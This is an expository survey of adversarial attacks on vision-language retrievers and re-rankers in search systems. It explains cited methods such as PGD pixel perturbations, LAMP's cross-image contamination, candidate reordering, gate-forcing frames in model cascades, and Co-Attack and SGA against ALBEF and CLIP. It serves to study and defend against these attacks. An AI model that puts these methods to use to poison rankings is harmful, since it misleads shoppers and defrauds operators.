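# Security of vision-language models in two-stage retrieval and re-ranking

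## How two-stage retrieval works and where vision-language models sit in it

Two-stage retrieval is a common design for searching large collections of images, document pages or products. A fast model, the first-stage retriever, searches the whole collection and returns a short list of candidates. A slower, more accurate model, the re-ranker, then ranks that list. In recent systems, one or both of these models is often a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that processes images and text together. A VLM can compare a picture with a written request, for instance to check whether the armchair in a photograph is the green version a shopper wanted.

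This design raises security concerns because outsiders often supply the items. Sellers upload their own product photographs, anyone can publish a web page, and many of them gain when their items rank higher. Someone who alters an image to mislead the retriever or the re-ranker can change what a shopper sees or what a chatbot tells its user. How hard this is depends on what each stage computes and how many items it lets through.

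### One query, step by step

Suppose a shopper photographs a blue armchair and types "the same one in green". Most of the work for this search happened earlier. The shop ran every product through an embedding model, which turns a picture, a text or both into a list of numbers (an embedding), and stored the results in an index. When the query arrives, the same model embeds it, and the index returns the products whose embeddings lie nearest. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In symbols:

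$$C(q) = \underset{d \in D}{\text{top-}n}\ \cos\big(f(q), f(d)\big)$$

Here q is the query, D is the collection, f is the embedding model, and C(q) is the list of n candidates. *Pailitao-VL* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's product search in this form, with about a billion items in the collection and about a hundred on the candidate list.

The re-ranker takes the query and the candidates and produces new scores or a new order. It receives only these candidates, so it cannot recover an item that the retriever left out. The system then keeps the top k items, where k is the cut-off. These may go to a person looking at a results page, an answering model that writes a reply from them, or a shopping agent that picks a product for the user.

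### Why joint reading needs a short list

An embedding model processes each item separately from the query, so the operator can do the heavy computation once, in advance. However, this loses some detail, because one fixed list of numbers has to represent the whole picture. Chen and colleagues give the example of a facelifted car that differs from its predecessor only in the contours of its headlights, a difference that such embeddings often lose. A re-ranker can preserve that difference because it processes the query and the candidate together and can compare any part of one with any part of the other, but it can't start this computation until the query arrives.

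*Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding model and a reranker from Alibaba, both built from the same VLM in versions with two and eight billion parameters (2B and 8B). Because the models share a base, the computation each stage needs is easy to compare. The 2B embedding model outputs 2,048 numbers per item, so comparing a query with one stored image takes 2,048 multiplications. Comparing it with a million images takes about two billion, which a modern graphics processor finishes in milliseconds. Vector databases skip most of these comparisons by searching approximately.

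The matching re-ranker is far slower. In *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) timed the 2B version on lists of 16 document pages, using one Nvidia H200 processor. Each list took 2.75 seconds and 29,600 tokens, the small units of text or image that the model processes. That is about 0.17 seconds a page, which is tolerable for a list of 16, but scoring the full million would take about 48 hours per query. Scoring the 16 pages in one batch cuts the time to 1.68 seconds, which would still mean 29 hours for the million. Ordinary photographs need fewer tokens than dense pages. In the same experiments, a prompt with 16 candidates took about 3,100 tokens for image search and 28,600 for document pages. Even if the time fell in proportion, one query over a million photographs would take more than five hours.

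Visual tokens account for most of this computation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Saliency to Discriminability* that a high-resolution image can contribute hundreds or thousands of them, and a prompt with twenty candidates multiplies that number by twenty. They propose discarding visual tokens that do not help to tell the candidates apart. Keeping only a fifth of the tokens preserved ranking quality on two standard photograph collections, but the measured speed-up was at most 1.45 times, which is too small to remove the need for a first stage.

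### Scoring one, comparing two, ordering several

A pointwise re-ranker scores each candidate alone. Qwen3-VL-Reranker works this way. Its prompt contains an instruction, the query and one candidate, and tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The system does not need the written answer. It takes the model's raw scores (logits) for the two words, before the model has produced either, and turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

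$$s = \text{sigmoid}(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

A candidate scores 0.5 if the two logits are equal and 0.88 if the "yes" logit is higher by 2. The system then sorts the candidates by score. A VLM available only through a paid interface can score candidates more crudely, by giving each one a rating. In *Semantic Search for 100M+ Galaxy Images Using AI-Generated Captions*, Koblischke, Parker and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate galaxy images from 1 to 10 for signs of gravitational lensing, the bending of light by a massive object. In their most expensive setting, they averaged five ratings per image.

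When a VLM scores each candidate in a separate prompt, the scores may not share a scale, which can worsen the ranking if the model has not been trained to rank. Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested Qwen3.8-27B, a general model without such training, on twelve image-retrieval tasks. The retriever alone put a correct item first for 74.9% of queries. Re-ranking its top 16 candidates with a separate yes/no question for each lowered that to 69.5%, while a single question about all 16 raised it to 76.8%. They suggest the lack of a common scale explains the gap, though they did not test this directly. Dedicated pointwise re-rankers learn a usable scale from ranking data, and the 8B Qwen re-ranker reached 78.4% on the same lists. The 2B version reached 74.5%, slightly below the retriever.

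Pairwise re-ranking compares two candidates at a time. With 16 candidates there are 120 possible pairs, so practical systems compare only some of them. *Dual-Route Top-K Retrieval with 1v1 VLM Reranking for the CoVR-R Challenge* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to composed video retrieval, in which the user supplies a video and a written change and the system looks for the video that would result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the current best candidate with one challenger at a time. The challenger took first place only if the model found a decisive error in the current best and none in the challenger. The test of about 300 queries required 1,008 comparisons. The team also tried asking the model to choose directly among several candidates, but the results were less stable.

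A listwise re-ranker orders several candidates in one prompt. In the single-question test above, Liu, Zhang and Xiao labelled the 16 candidates A to P and asked the model which one best matched the query. They ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave each letter, so one pass ordered the whole list.

Longer lists do not fit well into one prompt, so *AMBER* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed a VLM 10 of 50 candidates at a time. It treated each answer as a small tournament and updated a rating for every candidate, as chess federations do for players. The system averaged 24 model calls per query and made more calls when the order near the top was uncertain. Alibaba's product search splits its hundred candidates into chunks that the re-ranker can process in parallel. The model ranks the products within each chunk and also grades every product on a fixed four-level scale, so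 that the chunks can be merged.

The result of a listwise prompt can depend on the order of the candidates. VLMs also sometimes attach the description of one image to another. Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, guarded against such mix-ups by writing each candidate's label into the picture.

### Four places for a vision-language model

A VLM can serve as the embedding model, the re-ranker, the answering model or the agent that makes the final choice. The Qwen3-VL pair consists of two closely related models, one for embedding and one for re-ranking. Both accept text, photographs, document images and video. Li and colleagues trained the fast embedding model partly on the slower re-ranker's scores, so that it would imitate the re-ranker.

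Other systems use a VLM to re-rank results from a different kind of retriever. Koblischke and colleagues' galaxy search engine covers more than 100 million galaxies and uses embeddings from a model trained on astronomical images. They used GPT-4.1 only in a re-ranking experiment, where it scored the top 1,000 results of each search.

Dominguez-Dager and colleagues reduce VLM calls further. Their task is person re-identification, which means finding the same person in footage from other cameras. Their footage spans seven months, and people change clothes between recordings. Two specialised models search the gallery independently, and the system accepts their best match if they agree on it. Otherwise, it merges their short lists into one of at most 16 images, which a VLM then ranks. This rule removed 40% of the VLM calls without significantly reducing how often the right person ranked first.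 However, the two models were right only 74.9% of the time when they agreed, and the VLM could not correct the errors in the other quarter of those cases because it was not called.

In retrieval-augmented generation, an answering model comes after the ranking (Mei, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The system puts the retrieved items into this model's prompt with the user's question. Early systems converted images to captions first, which lost visual detail, while newer ones pass the images to the model directly.

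The accuracy of a model's answer depends heavily on which pages it receives from retrieval. *ViDoRe V3* by Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) is a benchmark of 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages of professional documents, from fields such as finance, energy and pharmaceuticals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 54.7% of the hard questions correctly with the best retrieval set-up, which supplied five page images and five text pages per question. It answered 64.7% correctly when given the pages that human annotators had marked as relevant.

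That dependence is a reason to put a careful filter in front of the answering model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM Is a Strong Reranker*, tuned a VLM to do this filtering and added visual noise when training the answering model so that it would handle poor images better. Liu, Zhang and Xiao point out that a company already running a large VLM to write answers could also use it for re-ranking, instead of running a separate model. This would be less secure, however, because an image that exploits a flaw in that VLM would encounter the same flaw in both re-ranking and answering.

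### Use in live search

Alibaba provides the most detailed first-hand account of VLMs in both stages of a live retrieval system. Pailitao, the image search on its shopping site Taobao, serves tens of millions of people a day, according to *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026). Chen and colleagues report that their embedding model takes 67 milliseconds per query and their listwise re-ranker takes 76 milliseconds. In live tests, the embedding model raised the value of goods sold by 2% across the platform, and the re-ranker raised it by 6% in standardised product categories. Gains of this size on a large shopping site explain why companies accept the expense of running VLMs, and give a sense of how much a higher ranking is worth to a seller.

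Other companies keep the VLM further from the live ranking. *MMRM* (2026) describes how the Chinese retailer JD feeds embeddings of product images and text into a conventional ranking model. Clicks rose by 0.42% and purchases by 0.35% in a week-long live test, and JD then deployed the model fully. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) explains how Pinterest uses fine-tuned VLMs to label search results during live experiments. Its engineers use the labels to judge whether a change to the ranking made results more relevant. An image that misled such a model could distort the evidence engineers use to choose the next ranking, but the image would not immediately move up in anyone's results.

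*PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer alternative to the two-stage design, in which a VLM takes the shopper's picture and text and generates the code of a matching product. Each code has three parts, each with 8,192 possible values. The model produces several codes at once, and these are the search results. In a live test on Taobao, the system raised transactions by 27% and the value of goods sold by 8.9%. Systems of this kind have no separate similarity search for an attacker to pass, so findings about attacks on two-stage pipelines do not automatically apply to them.

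### What re-ranking gains

Researchers measure the first stage mainly by recall@n, the share of relevant items that appear among the first n results. Later stages can't recover items that the first stage misses. In one test, Koblischke and colleagues hid 200 known gravitational lenses among 20,000 other galaxies. The embedding search placed 38 of the lenses in its top 1,000, a recall of 19%, so even a perfect re-ranker could have found only those 38. Re-ranking with GPT-4.1 raised the number of lenses in the top 100 from 7 to 13.

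For the order of the results, the usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It gives credit for every relevant item and reduces the credit as the item sinks down the list:

$$\text{DCG@}10 = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}10 = \frac{\text{DCG@}10}{\text{DCG@}10 \text{ of the best possible order}}$$

The grade g<sub>i</sub> measures how relevant the item at position i is. If a query has one relevant page, with grade 1, the score is 1 when the page comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.29 when it comes tenth. Papers often multiply the result by 100. Some, including the galaxy study, replace the grade g with 2<sup>g</sup> − 1, which doesn't change the score for relevant-or-not labels but does for finer grades.

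On ViDoRe V3, Li and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 52.9 with the 2B embedding model alone. Re-ranking its top 100 pages raised this to 60.8 with the 2B re-ranker and 66.7 with the 8B one. Liu, Zhang and Xiao used the same retriever and re-rankers but re-ranked only the top 16 pages, which raised the score from 53.0 to 59.2 with the 2B re-ranker and 62.0 with the 8B one. The two evaluations may differ in other details, but the results fit the idea that a stronger re-ranker benefits more from a longer list.

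A re-ranker does not always improve the ranking, and the size of any gain depends as much on the retriever as on the re-ranker. When Loison and colleagues placed jina-reranker-m0, which reads page images, behind a strong retriever, the score rose only from 57.6 to 57.8, and the ranking got worse on four of the ten document sets. A text re-ranker, used on text extracted from the same pages, raised the score from 50.4 to 63.6. Li and colleagues put jina-reranker-m0 behind their own weaker retriever, and the score rose from 52.9 to 57.8.

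Strong retrievers can also close much of the gap by themselves. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) presents the model that led the ViDoRe V3 leaderboard in February 2026, which scored 63.4 without a re-ranker. The model stores many embeddings per page instead of one, which preserves more detail but takes more space. Other work tries to get the same gain from re-ranking with less computation. On the older ViDoRe 2 benchmark, *RidgeRank* (2026) reports that a full VLM re-ranker raises nDCG@5 from 60.9 to 72.4, while a readout fitted on 154 queries raises it to 71.2 and needs much less computation.

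The table sets the main re-ranking results side by side. The measures differ, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study and re-ranker | Candidates | Format | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B | 100 | pointwise | nDCG@10, document pages | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| Liu, Zhang and Xiao, Qwen3.8-27B | 16 | listwise | nDCG@10, document pages | 53.0 | 60.9 |
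| Koblischke and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | pointwise | lenses in the top 100 | 7 | 13 |
| Dominguez-Dager and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | up to 16 | listwise | right person first | 51.4% | 64.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | pairwise | right video first | 91.4% | 95.3% |

### What an attacker can reach

All these results assume that nobody tampered with the collection. An attacker usually controls a few items and none of the models. A marketplace seller chooses the photographs and text of a listing, a web publisher controls a page, and a supplier may be able to add files to a company's document archive. An item made or altered for an attack is called a poisoned item. People who aren't allowed to add items can still send queries and study what comes back.

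Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can calculate exactly how a change to any pixel would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be scores or just an ordered page of results. An attacker without the target's weights can also try a transfer attack, which means building the image on a model whose weights are available and then trying it on the target. Alibaba has published the weights of the Qwen3-VL embedding and re-ranking models, so if a service runs them unchanged, anyone who finds out which model it uses has white-box access. GPT-4.1 is open only to black-box or transfer attacks. Because the two Qwen models are closely related, an image built to deceive the retriever might also deceive the re-ranker.

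Studies of image attacks usually set a perturbation budget, the most an attacker may change any pixel. A common budget is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice. This budget suits an attacker who has to keep a picture looking like the original. A seller who takes the product photograph does not have this limit and can add visible text or restage the scene, as long as buyers and moderators accept the result.

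The standard way to use up such a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the usual test for image classifiers in 2017. It repeats one small step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\big)$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the image after t steps and J is the quantity the attacker wants to raise. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>J shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise J. Each step changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises J. The projection Π<sub>ε</sub> then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the budget ε from its original value. PGD holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image, using the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

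The choice of J determines which stage the attack targets. Against a retriever, J can be the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a query's embedding. Against a pointwise re-ranker, it can be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". An attacker who does not know the exact query can average J over many likely ones. The attack is harder in practice because systems often resize and recompress images before the model receives them, which can erase part of a delicate pixel pattern. Listwise prompts add another difficulty, since the output also depends on the other candidates, which a seller preparing a photograph cannot know in advance.

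## Why a short candidate list makes the re-ranker a bottleneck and a target

Every result in a two-stage system passes through the re-ranker, so an attacker can exploit its effects on accuracy, compute and exposure. It can be a bottleneck for accuracy when the correct item is in the candidate list but does not come first. It can also be a bottleneck for compute, because VLM calls take too much of it to process a much longer list. It controls exposure because nobody downstream sees what it leaves out.

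### The right item is often listed but not first

Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, tested 190 open embedding models on photographs of packaged groceries. Each model had to match a photograph to one of 409 product descriptions. The best model placed the correct product among its first five results for 94.5% of photographs (Recall@5), but put it first for only 77.0% (Recall@1). A re-ranker that reorders those five results could therefore raise Recall@1 by at most 17.5 percentage points. For the remaining 5.5% of photographs, the correct product was not among the five.

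Many of these products look almost the same. In one example, the model had to tell chicken corn chowder from chicken and dumplings, both sold in red cans. Their embeddings lay within about 4 degrees of each other (a cosine similarity of 0.998). Maminta and Atienza concluded that ranking is now the bottleneck and recommended adding a re-ranker, though they did not build one. Their catalogue is tiny compared with a real shop's, so the percentages may not apply there. Near-ties also help attackers, because a very small change in score is enough to swap the ranks of two products.

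The gap can be much wider in larger collections. Chen and colleagues' system, AMBER, re-ranks 50 candidates in groups of ten. They tested it on CIRR, a benchmark in which each query combines a photograph with text describing a change to it. The retriever placed the target image in its top 50 for 96.9% of queries but put it first for only 48.8%. After an average of 24 VLM calls per query, AMBER put it first for 54.1%. So for about 43% of queries, the target was on the list but AMBER put another image first. Some of those images may also have fitted the request, but CIRR counts only one image per query as correct.

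### What each VLM call costs

Chen and colleagues describe the cost of re-ranking as a fixed budget of VLM calls:

$$B = b \cdot m$$

Here m is the number of queries and b is the average number of calls per query. On CIRCO, a similar benchmark with several correct images per query, each call took 1.9 seconds and used about 3,300 input tokens. AMBER uses the result of one call to choose the candidates for the next, so the calls must run one after another, and eight take about 15 seconds. Those eight calls cost only 0.014 yuan in total, but ten million searches a day would cost about 140,000 yuan daily.

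Even 24 calls can't compare every candidate with every other. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and a call with ten candidates covers 45 of them, so 24 calls cover at most 1,080. AMBER gives each candidate a priority and sends the ten highest to the VLM:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(r_i+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{v_i+1}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+g_i/\tau}$$

A candidate has higher priority if it is near the top of the current ranking (small r), if the VLM has seldom processed it (small v), or if its rating is close to a neighbour's (small g). The constant τ sets how much the rating gap matters. Before the first call, v is zero for every candidate and the ratings are evenly spaced, so the first group is always the retriever's top ten. A planted item in 40th place is on the candidate list, but the VLM may never process it.

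Extra calls bring diminishing gains. On CIRCO, Chen and colleagues measured mean average precision over the top five results, which rises as correct images move up. The score was 44.6 with the retriever alone, 55.7 with four calls per query and 58.8 with 24.

Longer lists can also make the VLM less reliable. When Dominguez-Dager and colleagues raised the limit from 16 to 40 candidates in their search for people across cameras, the share of queries with the right person in first place stopped improving, and the VLM moved the right person down the list more often. In one setting, the share of answers that were not valid rankings and needed correcting rose from 0.2% with short lists to 32% with 40 candidates.

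A smaller VLM would be cheaper to run, but it may not rank well without special training. Liu, Zhang and Xiao found that, without such training, Google's Gemma 4 models with at least 12 billion parameters improved document-page rankings, while the two smaller models made the rankings worse.

### What leaves the re-ranker is all that anyone sees

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a text-only shopping assistant. Its retriever passes ten product descriptions to the re-ranker, which passes five to an answering model, which recommends three. The answering model can ignore a bad description among its five, but it cannot use a good one that the re-ranker placed sixth.

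An attacker can benefit without reaching first place. If the answering model receives only the top five items, moving an item from sixth to fifth includes it and excludes a competitor. If a shopping agent receives only the top-ranked product, changing which product ranks first decides the purchase.

### The attacker's arithmetic

A poisoned item succeeds only if it enters the candidate list and then ranks within the cut-off. For an item x and a query q, the chance of success is:

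$$P(\text{success}) = P\big(x \in C(q)\big) \times P\big(x \in R_k(q) \mid x \in C(q)\big)$$

C(q) is again the candidate list, and R<sub>k</sub>(q) is the top k after re-ranking. The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor covers only cases where the item entered the list. Yin and colleagues use the same chain and add a final condition that the answering model must mention the product.

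Suppose a seller prepares two versions of a product photograph and wants first place. Version A enters the candidate list for 90% of relevant searches and comes first in 30% of those, so it succeeds in 27% of searches. Version B enters the list for only 30% but comes first in 80% of those, so it succeeds in 24%. Version B can rank higher once listed but enter the list less often if the change that raises the re-ranker's score also moves the image's embedding away from the query.

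A frozen-list test assumes that the item is already on the list, so it measures only the second factor. If the re-ranker behaved the same way in that test, A would score 30% and B would score 80%, making B look far more dangerous. An end-to-end test, in which the item has to pass each stage without help, would score A slightly higher than B.

The short list also gives a planted item much more weight. One planted item in a collection of a million products makes up a tenth of what the re-ranker processes if it reaches a list of ten. A re-ranker that chose at random would then put it first one time in ten. A good re-ranker should rank an irrelevant item lower, but the attacker now has to beat nine products instead of 999,999. Several planted items increase the share further, and five could fill a list of five.

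To enter the candidate list, an item only needs a higher retriever score than the last item that would otherwise have been included.

### Candidates that share a prompt

In pointwise re-ranking, altering one photograph changes only its own score. In listwise re-ranking, the model processes all the candidates together in one prompt. Its attention mechanism uses earlier tokens, including those from other images, when processing each token. An altered photograph can therefore change how the model processes photographs that the attacker did not alter.

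Vision-language models can mix information from different images even without an attack. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test of a small Qwen model on 500 pairs of images. The model had to choose between a correct caption for one image, a caption for the other, and a caption combining the two. It favoured the correct caption when it received one image, but when it received both, its probabilities for all three captions centred near chance.

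*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) uses this mixing in an attack. The attacker posts images online without knowing which other images a model will process with them, how many, or in what order. A seller whose photograph goes to a listwise re-ranker is in much the same position.

LAMP adds fixed pixel patterns to images, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Ishmam and colleagues trained the patterns on an open model, Mantis-CLIP, and then used them against other models, so this is a transfer attack. The training lowers the probability of the correct answer and pushes the model's internal values away from normal. It also includes what they call a "contagious" loss:

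$$L_{\text{ctg}} = -\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in \text{clean}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{altered}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

A<sub>ij</sub> measures how strongly token i, from an unaltered image or the text, draws on token j, from an altered image. The sum runs over the model's L layers and the H attention heads in each. Reducing this loss increases the influence of altered images on the rest of the prompt. Another term weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt, so that the attack depends less on position.

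Across seven models and five benchmarks, LAMP caused wrong answers 75.8% of the time with two altered images per prompt, compared with an average of 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks. Two altered images worked much better than one, but more than two added little. The attack worked best when the altered images came first, which fits the way attention draws on earlier tokens. On one benchmark, the full method succeeded 73.4% of the time and versions with fewer training terms succeeded 67% to 70%, so the contagious term alone does not explain most of the effect.

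LAMP tested the answering step alone, without a retriever. Its success rate counts wrong answers of any kind, so the experiment supports the idea that one seller's image could disrupt a shared ranking, but does not show that the seller could move a chosen product to the top.

### The effect of image order

An image's position in the prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Logit-Attention Divergence*, Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, which of eight images matched a description. An unbiased model would choose each position about 12.5% of the time, but LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh 49% of the time. When the correct image was seventh, it was right 98.9% of the time. It never chose the fourth image, even when that image was correct.

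Stronger models are less sensitive to order. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, asked 18 models questions about sets of images, showing each set in six orders. At least one order changed the answer in 10% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58% for a small Qwen model. Some of these changes come from randomness in the models' output, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt.

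Average accuracy can hide this effect. When Dominguez-Dager and colleagues swapped the order of their two retrievers' short lists in the prompt, the VLM changed its top choice in 18% to 31% of the queries it ranked, depending on the recording conditions. Overall accuracy moved by about two percentage points at most, because gains on some queries offset losses on others. An attacker targeting one particular search could still benefit from a changed top choice.

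In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) studied deliberate reordering in text-only recommendation. Their attacker tries up to 50 orders of the same 25 items and keeps the one that most helps a chosen item. The data recorded no user interest in the chosen items. Reordering lifted 12% of them into the top five in a film test and up to 57% in a book test. Scoring each item separately removed the effect, but in the film test it lowered nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.763.

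This attack requires control over the order of candidates in the prompt, which a marketplace seller normally lacks. But many systems list candidates in the retriever's order, so a seller who changes an item's retrieval score can also change its position. The first position is not always the best, since items in the film test did better in early-middle positions.

### Attacking the decision to call the VLM

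Some systems save money by calling an expensive model only for difficult queries. Attackers can also target the rule that makes this choice, often called a gate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked model cascades in *FORCED DEFERRAL*. In these cascades, a cheap VLM answers first, and a stronger one takes over if the cheap model's confidence falls below a threshold. Their attacker is a user who wants the stronger model's answers while the operator pays for them.

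The attack surrounds each image with a patterned frame 16 pixels wide, which takes up about 14% of the picture. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the frame to make the cheap model less certain without changing which answer it preferred. They divided the model's logits z by a number T, usually 3, to produce a flatter target:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, so if the model gives two answers 90% and 10%, dividing the logits by 3 changes these to about 68% and 32%. One trained frame works on many images. The attacker needs access to the logits of the lower-compute model or a similar one, but does not need to know the threshold or how the operator measures confidence.

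In most settings, the frame sent nearly all queries to the stronger model, even when the operator set the threshold to send only a small share. With one pair of Gemma models and a threshold meant to pass on 10% of queries, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 74.4% to 89.7%. JPEG compression weakened the attack more than adding noise or reducing colour depth did, but it did not restore normal behaviour. The experiment covered the whole cascade but did not include retrieval.

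Retrieval systems use similar gates. For example, the disagreement rule of Dominguez-Dager and colleagues calls the re-ranker only when two retrievers rank different items first. With lists of up to six candidates, this rule cut total computation by about a third, so an attacker who forced a call for every query would raise the operator's computation by about half. An attacker might instead prevent the call by getting both retrievers to rank the same poisoned item first. AMBER's budget has a related weakness in principle. It gives more calls to queries with closely rated candidates, so a user who kept submitting such queries could draw calls away from other users. None of these retrieval experiments included an attacker.

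### What the short list keeps out

The first stage also protects the re-ranker. A photograph altered so heavily that it no longer matches the search usually drops out before the VLM processes it. In the text pipeline that Yin and colleagues tested, retrieval removed about a fifth of the altered product descriptions. A list of ten can also hold at most ten poisoned items, however many the attacker uploads.

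This protection has limits. Removing a fifth of attacks at random would reduce the attacker's success rate by only a fifth. An attacker can also upload several items. If each of five items had an independent 20% chance of entering the list, the chance that at least one got in would be 67%.

The re-ranker can also filter out attacks, but an attacker can prepare for it. In the text-only experiments in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), poisoned passages reached the top ten for 73.2% of queries despite a re-ranker. An adaptive attack designed against a re-ranker of the same family raised this to 79.4%, though it took 42 minutes to prepare instead of 15.

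Shortening the list does not solve the problem either. Cutting it from 50 items to 10 raises the similarity score a poisoned item needs to enter, but each one that enters makes up a tenth of the list instead of a fiftieth. The cut also removes legitimate items. In Chen and colleagues' CIRR test, a list of 10 would have contained the target image for 86.6% of queries, compared with 96.9% for a list of 50.

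## Attacks on earlier image search and image-text matching systems

Before large VLMs took over re-ranking, image search systems combined a fast first stage with a slower joint stage. Researchers attacked these systems to remove the right match from the results, to reorder chosen products in a live shopping search, and to defeat a re-ranker meant to make results fair.

### How ALBEF retrieves and then matches

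ALBEF, which Salesforce researchers published in 2021, matches photographs with captions. An image encoder and a text encoder produce separate embeddings. A third network, the multimodal encoder, takes the output of both and produces a single joint embedding. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, describe how ALBEF searches with these parts. It compares the separate embeddings of all images and captions, keeps the top candidates, and ranks those by a matching score that it computes from the joint embedding:

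$$s_1(v,t) = \cos\big(f_I(v), f_T(t)\big), \qquad s_2(v,t) = \text{match}\big(f_M(f_I(v), f_T(t))\big)$$

Here v is an image, t is a caption, and f<sub>I</sub>, f<sub>T</sub> and f<sub>M</sub> are the image, text and multimodal encoders. The joint encoder works as a pointwise re-ranker because it scores each image-caption pair separately.

Both of ALBEF's stages use the same image encoder, so a pixel pattern that corrupts its output affects the candidate list and the final ranking. TCL, another model in these experiments, has the same architecture but was trained differently. OpenAI's CLIP has no joint encoder and ranks using only the separate image and text embeddings, so it has only the first stage.

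### Changing the image and the caption together

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, compared attacks on ALBEF's two stages. They used Flickr30K, whose test set has 1,000 photographs with about five captions each. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255 and replace one word in a caption. When the system searched for captions matching a photograph, the attack counted as successful at rank 1 if the top-ranked caption was wrong.

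In retrieval, the choice of stage made almost no difference. Attacks on the separate embeddings succeeded for 66.4% of photographs, and attacks on the joint embedding for 65.7%. The choice mattered more in visual entailment, where the model uses only the joint embedding to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence. Attacks on the joint embedding succeeded 52.7% of the time in that task, compared with 39.5% for attacks on the separate embeddings. In retrieval, the first stage gives an attacker a second way to cause an error.

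In these attacks, the image and the caption were altered independently, and the two changes sometimes cancelled out. In one example, altering the photograph alone changed the model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but altering both left the answer correct. Zhang, Yi and Sang designed Co-Attack to coordinate the changes. It replaces the word first, because words can't change by small steps, and then adjusts the pixels with the new caption in place. Against ALBEF, the image step maximises

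$$L\big(f_M(v',t'),\, f_M(v,t')\big) + \alpha\, L\big(f_M(v',t'),\, f_M(v,t)\big)$$

The prime marks an altered image or caption, and L measures how far apart two joint embeddings are. The first term favors pixel changes that add to the effect of the new word. The second term, weighted by α = 3, moves the altered pair away from the original pair. Against CLIP, which has no joint embedding, Co-Attack pushes the altered image's embedding away from those of the original image and the altered caption.

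Co-Attack's coordination helped more against CLIP than against ALBEF. On Flickr30K, it raised the attack's success rate at rank 1 from 64.0% to 73.8% for CLIP and from 65.7% to 70.6% for ALBEF. On MSCOCO, a larger set of captioned photographs, Co-Attack did slightly worse against ALBEF than the uncoordinated attack (58.8% compared with 60.5%).

### Why the attack weakened on other models

Co-Attack assumes white-box access. Lu and colleagues built its altered pairs on ALBEF and tested them against other models. With slightly different settings from the original study, Co-Attack succeeded for 77.2% of photographs on ALBEF itself, 15.2% on TCL and 23.6% on CLIP.

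They traced many of the failures to the other captions. Co-Attack pushes an image away from one caption, but each photograph has about five. Among the altered photographs that matched none of their captions in ALBEF, half matched one of the other captions in TCL. Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore pushes the image away from all of its captions at once, and does so at five image sizes:

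$$\max_{v'} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s \in S} \cos\big(f_T(t'_i),\, f_I(g(v',s))\big)$$

M is the number of captions, and g resizes the image to scale s. SGA uses only the separate embeddings, so it targets ALBEF's first stage. The attack still succeeded for 97.2% of photographs after the joint encoder had ranked the candidates. This figure does not show whether the right captions were left off the candidate list or the joint encoder ranked them low.

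SGA also transferred better, with 45.4% success on TCL and 33.4% on CLIP. But most of the effect on CLIP may have come from the changed words. Simpler attacks that altered only the image succeeded for 52.5% of photographs on ALBEF and 9.0% on CLIP. Attacks that altered only a word succeeded for 11.6% on ALBEF and 29.3% on CLIP, so SGA's image changes added little on CLIP. This makes the result less applicable to a marketplace, where a seller controls the product photograph but not the words a shopper types.

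### The 2026 transfer results

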